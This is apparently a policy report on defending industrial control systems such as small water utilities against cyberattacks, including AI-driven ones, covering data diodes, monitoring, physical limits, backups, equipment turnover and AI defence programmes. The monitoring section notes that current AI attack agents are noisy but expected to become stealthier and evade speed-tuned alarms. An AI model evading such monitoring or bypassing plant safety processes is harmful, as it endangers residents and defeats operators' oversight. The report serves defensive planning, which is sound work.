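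A data diode has no return path, so even an attacker who is much better at finding software flaws gains no advantage against the link itself. This makes it more secure than a firewall, which filters traffic in software and can let an attacker through if it has a flaw or a wrong setting. Nuclear power plants have used diodes for years because their operators work on site and have little need to control the plant remotely.

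Malicious software can still get in by another route, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, and a contractor's modem would bypass a data diode just as it bypasses a firewall. Software updates also have to come in, usually on a drive that staff should check first.

The case for data diodes rests mainly on their design, since no good statistics compare plants with and without them. Their main disadvantage is the loss of remote control, which matters most to a small utility whose operator can't be at every site. But many sites don't need constant commands. A PLC can run a well locally and report through a one-way link, and someone can drive out the few times a setting has to change.

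### Monitoring

Monitoring systems record the traffic on a control network and alert staff to anything unusual, such as an unfamiliar computer sending a new program to a PLC. They don't block the intruder, so they are useful only if someone understands the alert and acts on it in time.

Fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have network monitoring, according to a Dragos estimate cited in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. The report adds that 30% of the cases Dragos handled in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong, and that most of those plants had never recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Dragos has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells monitoring, but the lack of records would hamper any investigator.

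In the 2026 SANS survey, dedicated industrial monitoring detected 38% of incidents, more than any other method. Tools at the edge of the office network detected 31%, and human operators noticed 20%. These shares exclude undetected intrusions. Hinton points out that several of the survey's seven sponsors sell monitoring.

Slow detection is a larger problem. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that respondents detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. An alert after 20 hours helps investigators, but it comes too late to stop an attack that takes 16 minutes. Respondents cited budget most often as a barrier to better monitoring, at 43%. A small town also needs someone to answer alerts at night, though AI may eventually take over some of that work.

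For now, AI agents are fairly easy to notice. Ampyx Cyber describes a case from Google's investigators in which an agent checked its access rights 27 times in 23 seconds, much faster than a person would. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also considers current AI-driven attacks noisy but expects them to become stealthier, so alarms tuned to unusual speed could quickly become less effective.

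Comparing the program running on each PLC with a trusted copy, as the FBI and EPA recommend, is a cheaper form of monitoring. In July, one victim discovered altered programs after noticing that they differed between sites. The check detects changes even if the attack otherwise went unnoticed, provided the attacker has not also altered the trusted copy or the comparison tool.

### Limits that software cannot override

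The classic physical limit is a relief valve, but owners can also choose equipment that can't do serious harm. In the earlier chlorine example, the pump had to add 150 to 300 milligrams of chlorine a second as the flow varied between 100 and 200 litres a second. Suppose the owner buys a pump that can deliver at most 400 milligrams a second. At full speed and the lower flow, it would add 4.0 milligrams per litre. Impurities would use up 1.0 of that, leaving a residual of 3.0, below the 4.0 that US rules allow as a yearly average. A pump with ten times the capacity could add 40 milligrams per litre at the same flow.

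The small pump protects the town whatever commands the PLC or an AI system sends it. It protects less well if the flow drops far below the usual range, so the plant should still have a separate analyser that can cut the pump's power.

Some controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to their program unless somebody turns it by hand. The FBI and EPA recommend checking that the current program is sound, then keeping the switch locked except during maintenance. This costs nothing on controllers that already have the switch. At the Saudi plant that Triton hit in 2017, staff had left the safety controllers' keys in the position that allows changes, so the intruders could reprogram them remotely. Some switches exist only in software, which gives weaker protection.

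Physical limits built into equipment matter more now that CyberAv3ngers are manipulating safety controls, as Industrial Cyber Brief's *CyberAv3ngers now target safety controls on exposed controllers* (2026) reports. These limits also help with AI installed by the owner, which can create a similar risk without any attacker. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists bypassed safety processes among the dangers of adding AI to a plant.

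Physical limits prevent only the outcomes that an engineer foresaw, and they can fail, for example when a valve rusts shut. An attacker may also be satisfied with causing a safe shutdown. Adding a mechanical limit to an existing plant may require an engineering study and an outage, but choosing a smaller pump for a new plant may save money.

Engineers have decades of evidence that purely mechanical safety devices prevent accidents, but much less evidence about how well they withstand deliberate attacks. There is no record of a remote attack on such a device comparable to Triton, though cyber investigators seldom examine these devices.

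### Spare parts, offline backups and manual operation

Braham recovered quickly because it had a backup. Staff isolated the affected system, restored the backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The town's water tower usually holds enough for two days, ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports, so residents never lost their supply.

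A backup is most reliable when staff keep it offline, where an intruder on the network cannot alter it. They also need to check it before use, because a copy made after the break-in may contain the intruder's changes. Spare controllers matter too, because some damage cannot be repaired from a backup, as when Claude accidentally ruined the controller in Forescout's laboratory.

If staff can't restore the controls, they have to run the plant by hand. In Plymouth, a Minnesota city of about 80,000, attackers compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. Staff disconnected the devices and worked manually until they had restored communications. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, report that water levels and quality were unaffected.

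Few practitioners are confident that their industrial sites could run manually for long. In a SANS survey, only 15% said their critical processes were fully capable of sustaining safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said theirs were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

The result does not mean that 85% of plants would fail, because 40% of respondents gave no estimate, the survey covered many industries, and some processes move too fast for people to control. But the uncertainty is a weakness, because a crew that has never tried manual operation has to learn it during the emergency. In the 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had an exercised plan for reduced or manual operation. The questions differed between the surveys, so the figures don't establish a decline, but they suggest that many organisations with a plan could not rely on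 it for more than two days.

Two days may also be too short. Hinton reports that 31% of the incidents involving ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11% did so for one to three months.

Executives are more confident than the people who would do the work. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the office network were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The leaders were answering a different question, since losing the office network is milder than losing the control system. But their plans depend on staff who may never have practised, since Zorz reports that only 58% of programmes require plant managers and front-line staff to attend emergency exercises.

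Among organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in their disaster planning, 46% thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Better-funded organisations probably test more and recover faster anyway. All these figures are also predictions, and Hinton cites a finding by the data-protection company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

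The largest cost is labour. Keeping one person at a plant around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees. Braham's public works department has two people, who could cover every hour only by working 12-hour shifts with no days off. Stored water reduces the staffing needed, because a town with a full tower can run its pump for part of the day and send the operator home for the rest.

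### Consequence-driven engineering

Consequence-driven engineering works backwards from the few outcomes that an owner could never accept, whereas most security programmes start from a list of devices and their flaws. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the best-known version for power companies and other critical infrastructure.

Engineers and managers first agree on the harmful outcomes and rank them by how many people they would harm and how long recovery would take. They then trace everything each outcome depends on, including equipment, software, suppliers and staff. Next, they assume a skilled intruder is already inside and ask which of those dependencies could cause the outcome. Finally, they redesign the process so that no digital command can cause it, or so that someone has time to intervene.

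In a sewer lift station, for example, the unacceptable outcome is sewage spilling into homes or a river because the pump has stopped. A PLC reads the level in the station's tank and starts the pump. An engineer could add a float switch, wired directly to the pump's motor, that starts the pump whenever the level gets too high. The PLC would still handle normal operation and save energy, but its failure or corruption would no longer be enough to cause a spill. The float switch would not help during a power cut, so the analysis might also justify a generator or more storage.

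The method directs spending to where it prevents the most harm. A utility with 200 digital devices may find that only five can contribute to a disaster, and can protect those five with wiring, valves and storage while accepting some risk to the rest. The analysis also does not require an estimate of how likely an attack is, which nobody can make well for future AI systems.

The main weakness of engineering out the worst outcomes of an attack is that somebody has to think of those outcomes in advance. A team that studies one plant may miss a failure that involves several plants or a shared supplier. The work also needs people who know the process thoroughly, and a town with two public works employees probably can't spare one. Shared designs could help, since thousands of small wells and lift stations work in much the same way. The evidence so far consists mainly of case studies and pilot projects,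 because a plant that has removed a route to disaster can rarely prove that an attacker would have taken it.

### The July 2026 water attacks as a test

The July attackers looked for exposed controllers with default passwords. Taking those controllers offline, or putting them behind a well-secured gateway, would have prevented nearly all the known intrusions. Strong passwords alone would probably have stopped many of them.

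More expensive measures would have added less protection. Separating the office network from the plant network does little for a controller at a water tower with its own cellular connection. Monitoring would not have kept the attackers out, but it might have helped staff in Braham realize sooner that they had been hacked. They concluded this only after learning that at least four other communities had the same trouble.

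Among the physical measures, directly wired floats could have reduced the flooding that some victims reported, and stored water kept Braham supplied. The Hacker News (2026) reports that South St. Paul and Maple Plain also maintained their services after the attacks affected their automated controls.

Utilities that were unaffected provide only weak evidence that protective measures work. Marshall Independent's *Water systems on alert* (2026) reports that the city of Marshall found no sign of a breach. The city's water operations manager stressed encryption and rules about which devices may connect, but he did not claim that these had protected the city. Most Minnesota utilities were unaffected, and some may not have owned the equipment the attackers were looking for.

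No utility has published what prevention would have cost, but Braham's experience gives some idea. *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) reports that the city disconnected its treatment plant from the internet after the attack, so anyone changing the treatment must now be inside the plant. Mayor Nate George said that hiring another employee or buying new security technology would strain the budget.

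Full disconnection is much more expensive for a city with many sites. If each of Plymouth's 16 affected sites needed an extra half-hour visit every day, the visits would take eight hours a day and cost about $146,000 a year, assuming labour costs $50 an hour. A private cellular network or a shared gateway would probably cost less and keep remote monitoring available. Disconnection therefore suits a single plant with staff nearby, such as Braham's, but Plymouth has good reason to pay for secure remote access.

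### Which measures hold up against stronger attackers

The basic measures still work against today's AI tools. According to Ampyx Cyber, CISA concluded on November 30 that these tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the weaknesses that attackers exploit. But in AISI's Zero Energy tests, models found routes that the designers had not deliberately built, which is a reason to expect better attacks as well as more of them.

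The most durable measures are those that do not depend on the attacker's limitations. No experiment has established the following order, which reflects what has to remain true for each measure to work:

| Rank | Measure | What it depends on | Cost in daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical limits | Sound equipment and the right choice of limit | Less freedom to adjust the process |
| 2 | Manual operation, storage and offline backups | Trained staff, clean copies and enough time | Drills, extra staff and idle stock |
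| 3 | Full disconnection or one-way links | Nobody bringing in a connection or infected device | No remote control |
| 4 | Secure gateway with multi-factor login | Gateway software without exploitable flaws | Slower access and frequent updates |
| 5 | Separate networks | Every permitted connection being safe | Engineers' time to maintain the rules |
| 6 | Monitoring | Attackers being noticeable and staff being quick | Someone on call |
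| 7 | Strong passwords alone | Secrecy, and protocols that check them | Very little |

The measures in the lower half of the table depend heavily on attackers lacking skill or patience. An AI agent can keep probing a firewall at little cost. Monitoring catches an intruder who hurries but may miss one who spreads the same work over six months. These measures are still worth having, because most attackers will continue to lack skill or patience for some time and passwords cost almost nothing.

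Combining several protective measures helps less than it may seem, because they can share a weakness. If a gateway, a firewall and a monitoring system each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But if one administrator's password can disable all three, the combination protects the system only as long as that password stays secret. A capable attacker will look for such a shared weakness, and a utility that leaves all its security to one contractor may have one without knowing it. Adding a mechanical valve helps more than adding a fourth piece of software, because the valve has almost no weaknesses in common with the other three measures.

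Manual operation ranks high because it works the same way however skilled the intruder is. It is less reliable when many plants are attacked at once. A contractor who can restore two plants a day would need 15 days to reach 30 utilities, roughly the number affected in Minnesota. An AI-driven campaign could hit many more at once and exhaust the supply of spare controllers and specialists. A plant that can run by hand for two days would be well prepared for an isolated attack but might fail during a national one.

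Owners who adopt the durable measures also lose some of the benefits that led them to connect their plants. Engineers cannot fine-tune a disconnected process from headquarters or let a supplier diagnose a fault remotely, and a plant with fixed limits has less room to increase output when demand is high. Complete disconnection would be impractical for a power grid, which has to balance supply and demand from minute to minute.

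These burdens affect how long a measure lasts. An operator who has to drive to a well every night has a strong incentive to install a modem, which may stay there after the operator retires. So although full disconnection holds up well against attackers, the plant's own staff can easily undo it. Owners can reduce the temptation by giving operators a safe way to view readings from home, and by reserving the strictest limits for the few pumps, valves and breakers that could cause a disaster.

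## Old equipment and how slowly it is replaced

Owners rely on gateways, valves and manual controls partly because they cannot quickly replace weak controllers. Industrial equipment lasts so long that many devices running plants today will still be in use in the late 2030s, when attackers will probably have far more capable AI.

### Service lives

NIST's range of 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, describes OT in general, so it is only a rough guide to the life of a particular PLC or SCADA server.

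Better figures exist for protective relays, the devices that detect faults on power lines and signal breakers to open. General Electric's manual for one digital model, *D30 Line Distance Protection System*, gives an expected service life of 20 years in a controlled indoor environment. Rod Hughes Consulting, an engineering consultancy, cites figures from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, of about 20 years for protection and control equipment and about 40 for the heavy plant it serves, such as transformers.

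Many relays stay in service for more than 20 years. T&D World's *Research Study* (2019) summarises a survey in which North American utilities estimated that, on average, 44% of their relays had been in service for more than 15 years. Canadian utilities put the share at 61%. If a utility replaces its relays at an even rate, a 44% share implies that they last about 27 years ((27 − 15) ÷ 27 ≈ 44%). The Canadian figure implies about 38 years. The respondents were guessing, and the calculation doesn't fit a utility that installed most of its relays in one decade, but 20 years still looks too low as an estimate of how long relays last. SEL, a relay manufacturer, describes a utility that found many of its protective devices were 25 to 40 years old.

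An electromechanical relay works with coils and contacts and has no software for an intruder to alter, so the oldest relays are not necessarily the easiest to attack. A digital replacement gives the utility remote readings and needs less inspection, but it adds a computer to the substation. Early digital devices with network connections are probably a greater concern than the mechanical ones they replaced.

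SCADA software runs on ordinary computers, which an owner could in principle replace every few years, but the software often prevents this. According to CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024), some plant programs may run only on unsupported operating systems such as Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014.

### Why owners replace equipment late

The simplest reason owners keep old equipment is that it still works. A well-made digital relay can have a low failure rate after 20 years, and the owner of a controller that has run a pump reliably since 2010 has no operational reason to replace it. Replacing it means taking the pump out of service, rewiring the cabinet, rewriting the control program and testing everything again. Each step could introduce a new fault.

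Safety rules add to the work of replacing equipment and can keep insecure systems in place. CISA notes that some plants need extensive safety testing after a software update, for example where the equipment controls highly combustible materials. A new controller can require at least as much testing. Some nuclear plants keep decades-old systems because engineers have already validated them, and a more secure replacement would have to be validated too.

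Manufacturers also discontinue products long before the last customer stops using them. In the forum thread *Life expectancy of microprocessor-based protective relays (IED)*, an engineer posting as "old field guy" described relays more than 20 years old at a company that replaced its laptops every five years. Another engineer replied that most manufacturers stop supporting a relay's communication software when they stop supporting the relay. These are only forum posts, but they fit NIST's observation that support for OT sometimes comes from a single vendor. Some vendors' licences forbid third-party security products, and an owner who installs one without approval can lose support for the whole system.

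Regulated utilities also have a financial reason to wait. They recover the price of equipment through customers' bills over a period the regulator accepts, often 15 years according to Rod Hughes Consulting. Suppose a utility buys a relay for $15,000, recovers $1,000 a year, and replaces it after six years. The utility still has $9,000 on its books, and it has to persuade the regulator that customers should pay for both the old relay and the new one. Utilities also plan large purchases years ahead, so a threat that emerges this year may not affect what they install until the next planning round.

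### Why patches wait

Installing a patch is much cheaper than buying a new controller, but it still requires testing and a planned outage. NIST notes that some systems also need revalidation.

Good industry-wide figures on the resulting delays are scarce, but rules and maintenance schedules give some idea. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives operators of larger facilities 35 days to evaluate a new security patch. They then have another 35 days to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk some other way, and that plan can postpone installation until a later outage. If patches appear at random times and are installed only during shutdowns, the average wait is six months at a plant that shuts down once a year and 18 months at one that shuts down every three years.

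Some relays go much longer between planned inspections. SEL reports that NERC's rules call for testing digital relays every 12 years and electromechanical ones every six. A utility that updated its digital relays only during these tests would install the average patch six years after its release. This is an extreme case, because utilities can take a relay out of service sooner, but they have few occasions to do so when the relay is reliable.

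When a plant patches slowly, faster attacks increase its exposure only modestly. If attackers need a month to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and the plant takes six months to install the patch, it is exposed for five months. If AI cuts the attackers' time to a day, the exposure rises to almost six months, an increase of about a fifth. An office that takes a month to install the patch is affected more, because it goes from no exposure to nearly a month. AI probably does more harm to slow plants by making many obscure flaws worth exploiting, including flaws in discontinued products that will never get a patch.

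### How long turnover takes

A simple formula shows how slowly ordinary replacement improves security. If owners replace devices evenly over a life of *L* years, the share they have replaced after *t* years is

*t* / *L*

With a 20-year life, owners replace 25% in five years. This helps only if the new devices are secure. If secure models reach the market after a delay of *d* years, the share of secure devices is

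(*t* − *d*) / *L*

With a two-year delay, only 15% of devices are secure after five years. The following figures are illustrative and assume the same delay.

| Service life | Secure after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 20% | 53% | 87% |
| 20 years | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| 27 years | 11% | 30% | 48% |
| 40 years | 8% | 20% | 33% |

Owners who replace their devices on a 20-year cycle replace 5% of them each year. By AISI's February 2026 estimate, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete grows about 5.9-fold each year. These rates measure different things, but even if AI progress slowed greatly, ordinary replacement would be too slow to protect most plants from the models of the next five years.

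The delay also leaves insecure equipment in place long after it ends. In the 20-year example, owners install new but still insecure devices in 10% of their positions during the first two years. Because those devices are new, owners will replace them among the last. An insecure controller that a utility installs in 2027 could still be running in 2047.

### Full replacement, compensating controls or the riskiest devices first

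A government could try to speed up replacement by paying to replace everything early. For a utility with 1,000 devices on a 20-year cycle, finishing in five years would mean replacing 200 a year instead of 50, which would require roughly four times as many outages and engineers. If every utility did this at once, they would compete for the same specialists. Owners would also discard equipment with years of life left, and the new models would have flaws that nobody had found yet.

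Compensating controls, which protect a device from outside, are much faster to install. One gateway can shield dozens of old controllers, and owners can buy good gateways now. Gateways also resemble office equipment, which NIST expects to last three to five years. With a five-year life and no delay, the formula gives 100% turnover in five years. Owners who put the security in the gateway can therefore renew it several times during the life of one PLC. However, anyone who gets past the gateway can manipulate the old controller as easily as before, and someone has to maintain the gateway for as long as the controller stays in use.

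Replacing the riskiest devices first is a compromise. Suppose 100 of the utility's 1,000 devices account for 60% of the expected harm from attacks, because they control dangerous processes or are easy to reach. With the same two-year delay, the utility installs 150 secure devices in five years. If it replaces devices by age and age is unrelated to risk, it removes about 15% of the expected harm. If it starts with the riskiest 100, it removes about 62%. These numbers are also invented, and the results hold only if each secure device removes all the harm its predecessor could have caused.

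The US government already applies a version of this rule to its own cryptography. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) requires federal agencies to identify systems that cannot support the newer algorithms and prioritize them for replacement or retirement. For other systems, agencies must fit the upgrades into planned hardware replacements. A utility could rank its controllers in the same way, though it should also consider what each one can physically do. A device that cannot support modern security may still be a low priority if it only reports the temperature of a storeroom.

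For most owners, it makes sense to put compensating controls around all the old equipment first, replace a few dangerous devices early, and replace the rest on the normal cycle. This plan depends on owners knowing which devices they have, and many do not.

### Buying secure equipment

Because devices last so long, a purchase can determine a plant's security for decades. Secure-by-design purchasing means asking for products that arrive with protections built in and switched on. For a PLC, this could mean a unique password on each unit, a check on who sent a command and a guaranteed period of security updates.

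The best time to secure a control system is before installation. NIST warns that if an owner lacks the time and resources to secure a system before putting it into service, no one is likely to do it later. It also notes that owners expand or update existing systems much more often than they design new ones. This limits what a secure product can achieve, since a new controller may have to use an insecure protocol to communicate with 15-year-old equipment.

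A town buying three controllers has little influence over a global manufacturer, and a small utility may not know what to ask for. Shared contract terms would help with both problems, and so would legal requirements that apply to every manufacturer, like those in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Its main obligations apply from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The European Union (2024) set a minimum support period of five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. According to Sorena's guide to the law, support should last longer if the manufacturer can reasonably expect longer use. With only five years of support, an industrial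 controller that runs for 20 years would spend the last 15 without guaranteed fixes.

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The law firm Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026) explains that these reporting duties also cover older products. Learning about a flaw may prompt the owner of a discontinued controller to disconnect it, even if no patch is available.

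The law will do much less for equipment already in service, because it regulates manufacturers and does not require plant owners to replace anything. Products that reached the market before December 2027 must meet the main requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them, and identical spare parts are exempt, so owners can keep repairing old equipment to its original design. Counting from December 2026, the delay *d* for European buyers is about one year. If every new controller complied from December 2027, a 20-year replacement cycle would put compliant devices in 20% of positions by December 2031.

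Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) notes that member states may add to the law's requirements for products they buy or use for specific purposes, such as national security, if the additions are necessary and proportionate. The law may also improve products outside Europe, since large manufacturers have good reason to sell one design everywhere, but they could instead keep selling older, cheaper models where the law does not apply.

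### Cryptography that owners cannot update

Some old devices have cryptography built into their hardware, so a mathematical weakness in it could last as long as the devices themselves.

Public-key cryptography is the kind most at risk. A manufacturer can sign an update with its private key, and a controller can use the matching public key to check that the update is genuine. Remote-access gateways also use public-key cryptography to identify users. In some devices, the algorithm is built into a chip that no update can change. Cassie Crossley, a security executive at the equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric, discusses such devices in PQShield's *The Crypto Agility Paradox*. PQShield sells replacement cryptography, so it benefits from concern about these devices.

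On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so the public cannot tell which industrial devices, if any, the weaknesses affect. The companies said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

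CISA's 2024 guidance on quantum computing shows what a practical break of public-key cryptography could mean. An attacker could pose as a trusted user, alter messages without detection or make malicious software look like a genuine update. But CISA notes that OT relies on cryptography less than offices do. A PLC that accepts any correctly formed command has no signature check to defeat. The greater danger is to the gateways that protect such devices, and to newer controllers that check signatures with an algorithm their owners cannot change. Owners can usually update a gateway, so the controllers could be harder to fix.

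The US government wants a quick move to quantum-resistant encryption. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1. An earlier executive order had moved the federal deadline for the full transition from 2035 to 2030. Neither deadline applies to a town's water utility. Even if every new device supported quantum-resistant algorithms today, owners who replace their equipment over 20 years would have replaced only a fifth of it by the end of 2030.

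Many existing devices cannot run the new algorithms. Forescout found that only 16% of medical OT devices could support them (reported in Coker 2026, *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition*), though the share at utilities may be quite different. One reason devices cannot run them is limited memory. A common version of the new key-exchange algorithm needs about 4.7 kilobytes for its two keys and one encrypted message, which is 14% of the memory in a controller with 32 kilobytes. The calculations need more memory, and so does the software that runs the plant.

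Owners can have a gateway handle the new cryptography for such devices. The connection between the gateway and the device remains unprotected, which may be acceptable inside a locked building but is riskier over a radio link to a remote pump. CISA also recommends separating networks and adding login checks that do not depend on the vulnerable mathematics, such as some physical tokens.

Even the new algorithms may need replacing. Otto reports that earlier that week Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. The company found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. This research is unrelated to the weaknesses in the December 5 announcement. A manufacturer that built ML-DSA permanently into a chip would still be relying on it to stay secure for 20 or more years,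 while AI is getting better at finding flaws in mathematics.

Buyers can avoid that bet by asking for crypto agility, which NIST defines as the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms, including those in hardware, while preserving security and ongoing operations. For a controller, this requires spare memory and a secure way to install the new algorithm. Official purchasing advice is still limited. CISA's January list of product types (CISA, 2026) concentrates on products such as cloud services and web software. In *Why The Post-Quantum Shift Could Leave Older IT Systems Behind*, Alspach (2026) reports that Jason Soroko, a cryptography specialist at the certificate company Sectigo, expects some older systems to remain "fully operational—and utterly insecure" well past 2035. Soroko was talking about office technology, which owners replace several times faster than plant controllers.

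## Using AI to defend industrial systems

A model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner close that route. How much this helps a plant depends on how much of the owner's work AI can do, because finding a flaw is an early step and the last step often requires a technician at the equipment.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

AI has its strongest record in finding software flaws. In spring 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. By early June the project had found more than 10,000 high-severity vulnerabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries* reports that independent reviewers checked 1,752 serious findings and confirmed more than 90%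 of them. Several participants said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

The first participants were mainly large technology and finance companies, so these results are weak evidence about controllers. Plant owners usually can't run the same search because the manufacturer keeps the source code. People also have to confirm each finding and write a fix, and Anthropic has acknowledged that this work is now the bottleneck. Suppose a controller manufacturer used to find five flaws a month and could fix ten. If it finds 50 with AI but still fixes ten, its backlog grows by 40 flaws a month. An attacker with a similar model could find some of those unfixed flaws.

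Owners also need a list of what they have connected. AI can compile one from purchase records, old drawings and recorded network traffic much faster than an engineer can. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* recommends reviewing the programs on a plant's PLCs to find undocumented connections, and AI can read those programs too. But a contractor's cellular modem may not appear in any drawing or send anything over the plant's own network, so someone has to go to the pumping station and open the cabinet to find it.

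AI is well suited to reading logs because there are so many and most are dull. If an operator would otherwise ignore a night's alerts, a model can go through them and pass on the few that matter. But most industrial networks have no monitoring, so they have no logs for a model to read.

Responding to an intrusion is harder than detecting it. New guidance from CISA on December 3 calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions (Eddy, 2026). In an office, software can cut a suspicious laptop off the network within seconds, and a false alarm does little harm beyond annoying an employee. Cutting off a PLC could leave a pump without control, so a plant needs an operator who can judge whether the process will stay safe.

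Offices often use a standard severity score to decide which flaws to fix first. The Cloud Security Alliance advises plants to also consider the actual effect on operations. AI can match manufacturers' advisories to a plant's drawings and draft a ranking in minutes. If the drawings are out of date, the ranking will be wrong in ways that only someone who knows the plant is likely to notice.

Models can also write patches. A manufacturer can test a patch on its own controllers, but not with every combination of pumps, valves and older devices that its customers have attached. Each owner has to repeat part of the testing and wait for a shutdown to install the patch. An office can usually reverse a bad patch the same day, but a plant may lose production or water pressure while staff work out what went wrong.

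The following invented example shows how much the last steps matter. It assumes that AI makes finding, confirming and repairing a flaw ten times faster and changes nothing else.

| Days needed to | Office, without AI | Office, with AI | Plant, without AI | Plant, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Confirm it and write a fix | 60 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Test the fix on site | 5 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
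| Wait to install it | 5 | 5 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 300 | 219 |

AI saves 81 days in each of the office and the plant, which is 81% of the office's total but only 27% of the plant's. Even if finding and repairing took no time, the plant would still need 210 days.

AI may therefore help most with protections that don't change the controller's program. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that only 12 of a given system might exist in the world, too few for a security company to build a product for, even if a city depends on them. AI agents could make it affordable to write protections for those 12. For instance, a firewall in front of the controller could pass only the few commands the plant uses. An engineer would still have to confirm that these include the commands needed in an emergency. Wieczorek cautioned that AI will not solve the problems of trust and responsibility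 that such decisions involve.

### Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the Cyber Mission, which it describes as a long-term commitment to securing systems that everyone depends on. One part, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, concerns operational technology in power grids, water systems and transport. The other, OSS Scanner, is a free service that searches open-source software for flaws.

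The infrastructure programme gives companies that already protect or equip plants access to Anthropic's most capable models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. The companies use this help to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. Of the 11 founding partners, four are consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC), two make industrial equipment (Hitachi and Rockwell Automation) and five are security companies (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Nozomi Networks, Dragos and Insane Cyber).

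Working through these companies makes sense because a two-person water department has no time to learn a new AI tool and may already have a contractor who could use one. Equipment makers such as Rockwell can also fix a flaw once for all their customers. This approach helps less when a utility cannot afford to work with any of these companies.

Anthropic did not put a figure on the resources. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the company also didn't specify whether partners get the models free or who pays for the computing. It was also unclear how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting a utility, and the programme's value to a plant depends mostly on this step.

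Anthropic acknowledged these limits in its announcement, writing that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). It also conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Its first step is to work with a small group of providers and learn which approaches are practical. At the launch, Anthropic said several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities, but a plant's safety depends on how many of those fixes reach working equipment.

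Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the long-term goal is to automate most of the sorting and patching of flaws. OSS Scanner is already a step in that direction, because it sends its reports to software maintainers without human review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and they can easily discard a mistaken report. Constantin adds that Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000. A plant owner who installed a faulty automated fix could lose far more than that in an hour.

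StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes an earlier Anthropic programme, from June, that offers state, local, tribal and territorial governments a share of up to $15 million in credits for using Claude. Smaller governments are eligible for up to $100,000 each, so the credits would cover 150 grants of the maximum size. They can't be spent on a technician's visit or a new controller. By October, Anthropic had given models and technical support to more than half of US states.

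### Project Watershed 250 in Texas

The White House launched Project Watershed 250 on August 31, 2026, as a six-month pilot for water and wastewater utilities in Texas. *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water* (Coker, 2026) reports that the help is free and open to rural utilities. *Texas becomes testing ground for new defense against attacks* (News Radio KOTA, 2026) reports that an official told Fox News that planning had begun the year before and that the pilot was not a response to the July attacks.

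*Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists thirteen companies that provide services, including Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks, Forescout and Dragos. The EPA and CISA are the federal partners, and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, oversees the work. Specialists attack a utility's network with its permission, identify weaknesses and then strengthen the system. Participants also get hands-on help with repairs, which a small utility probably needs more than another list of problems.

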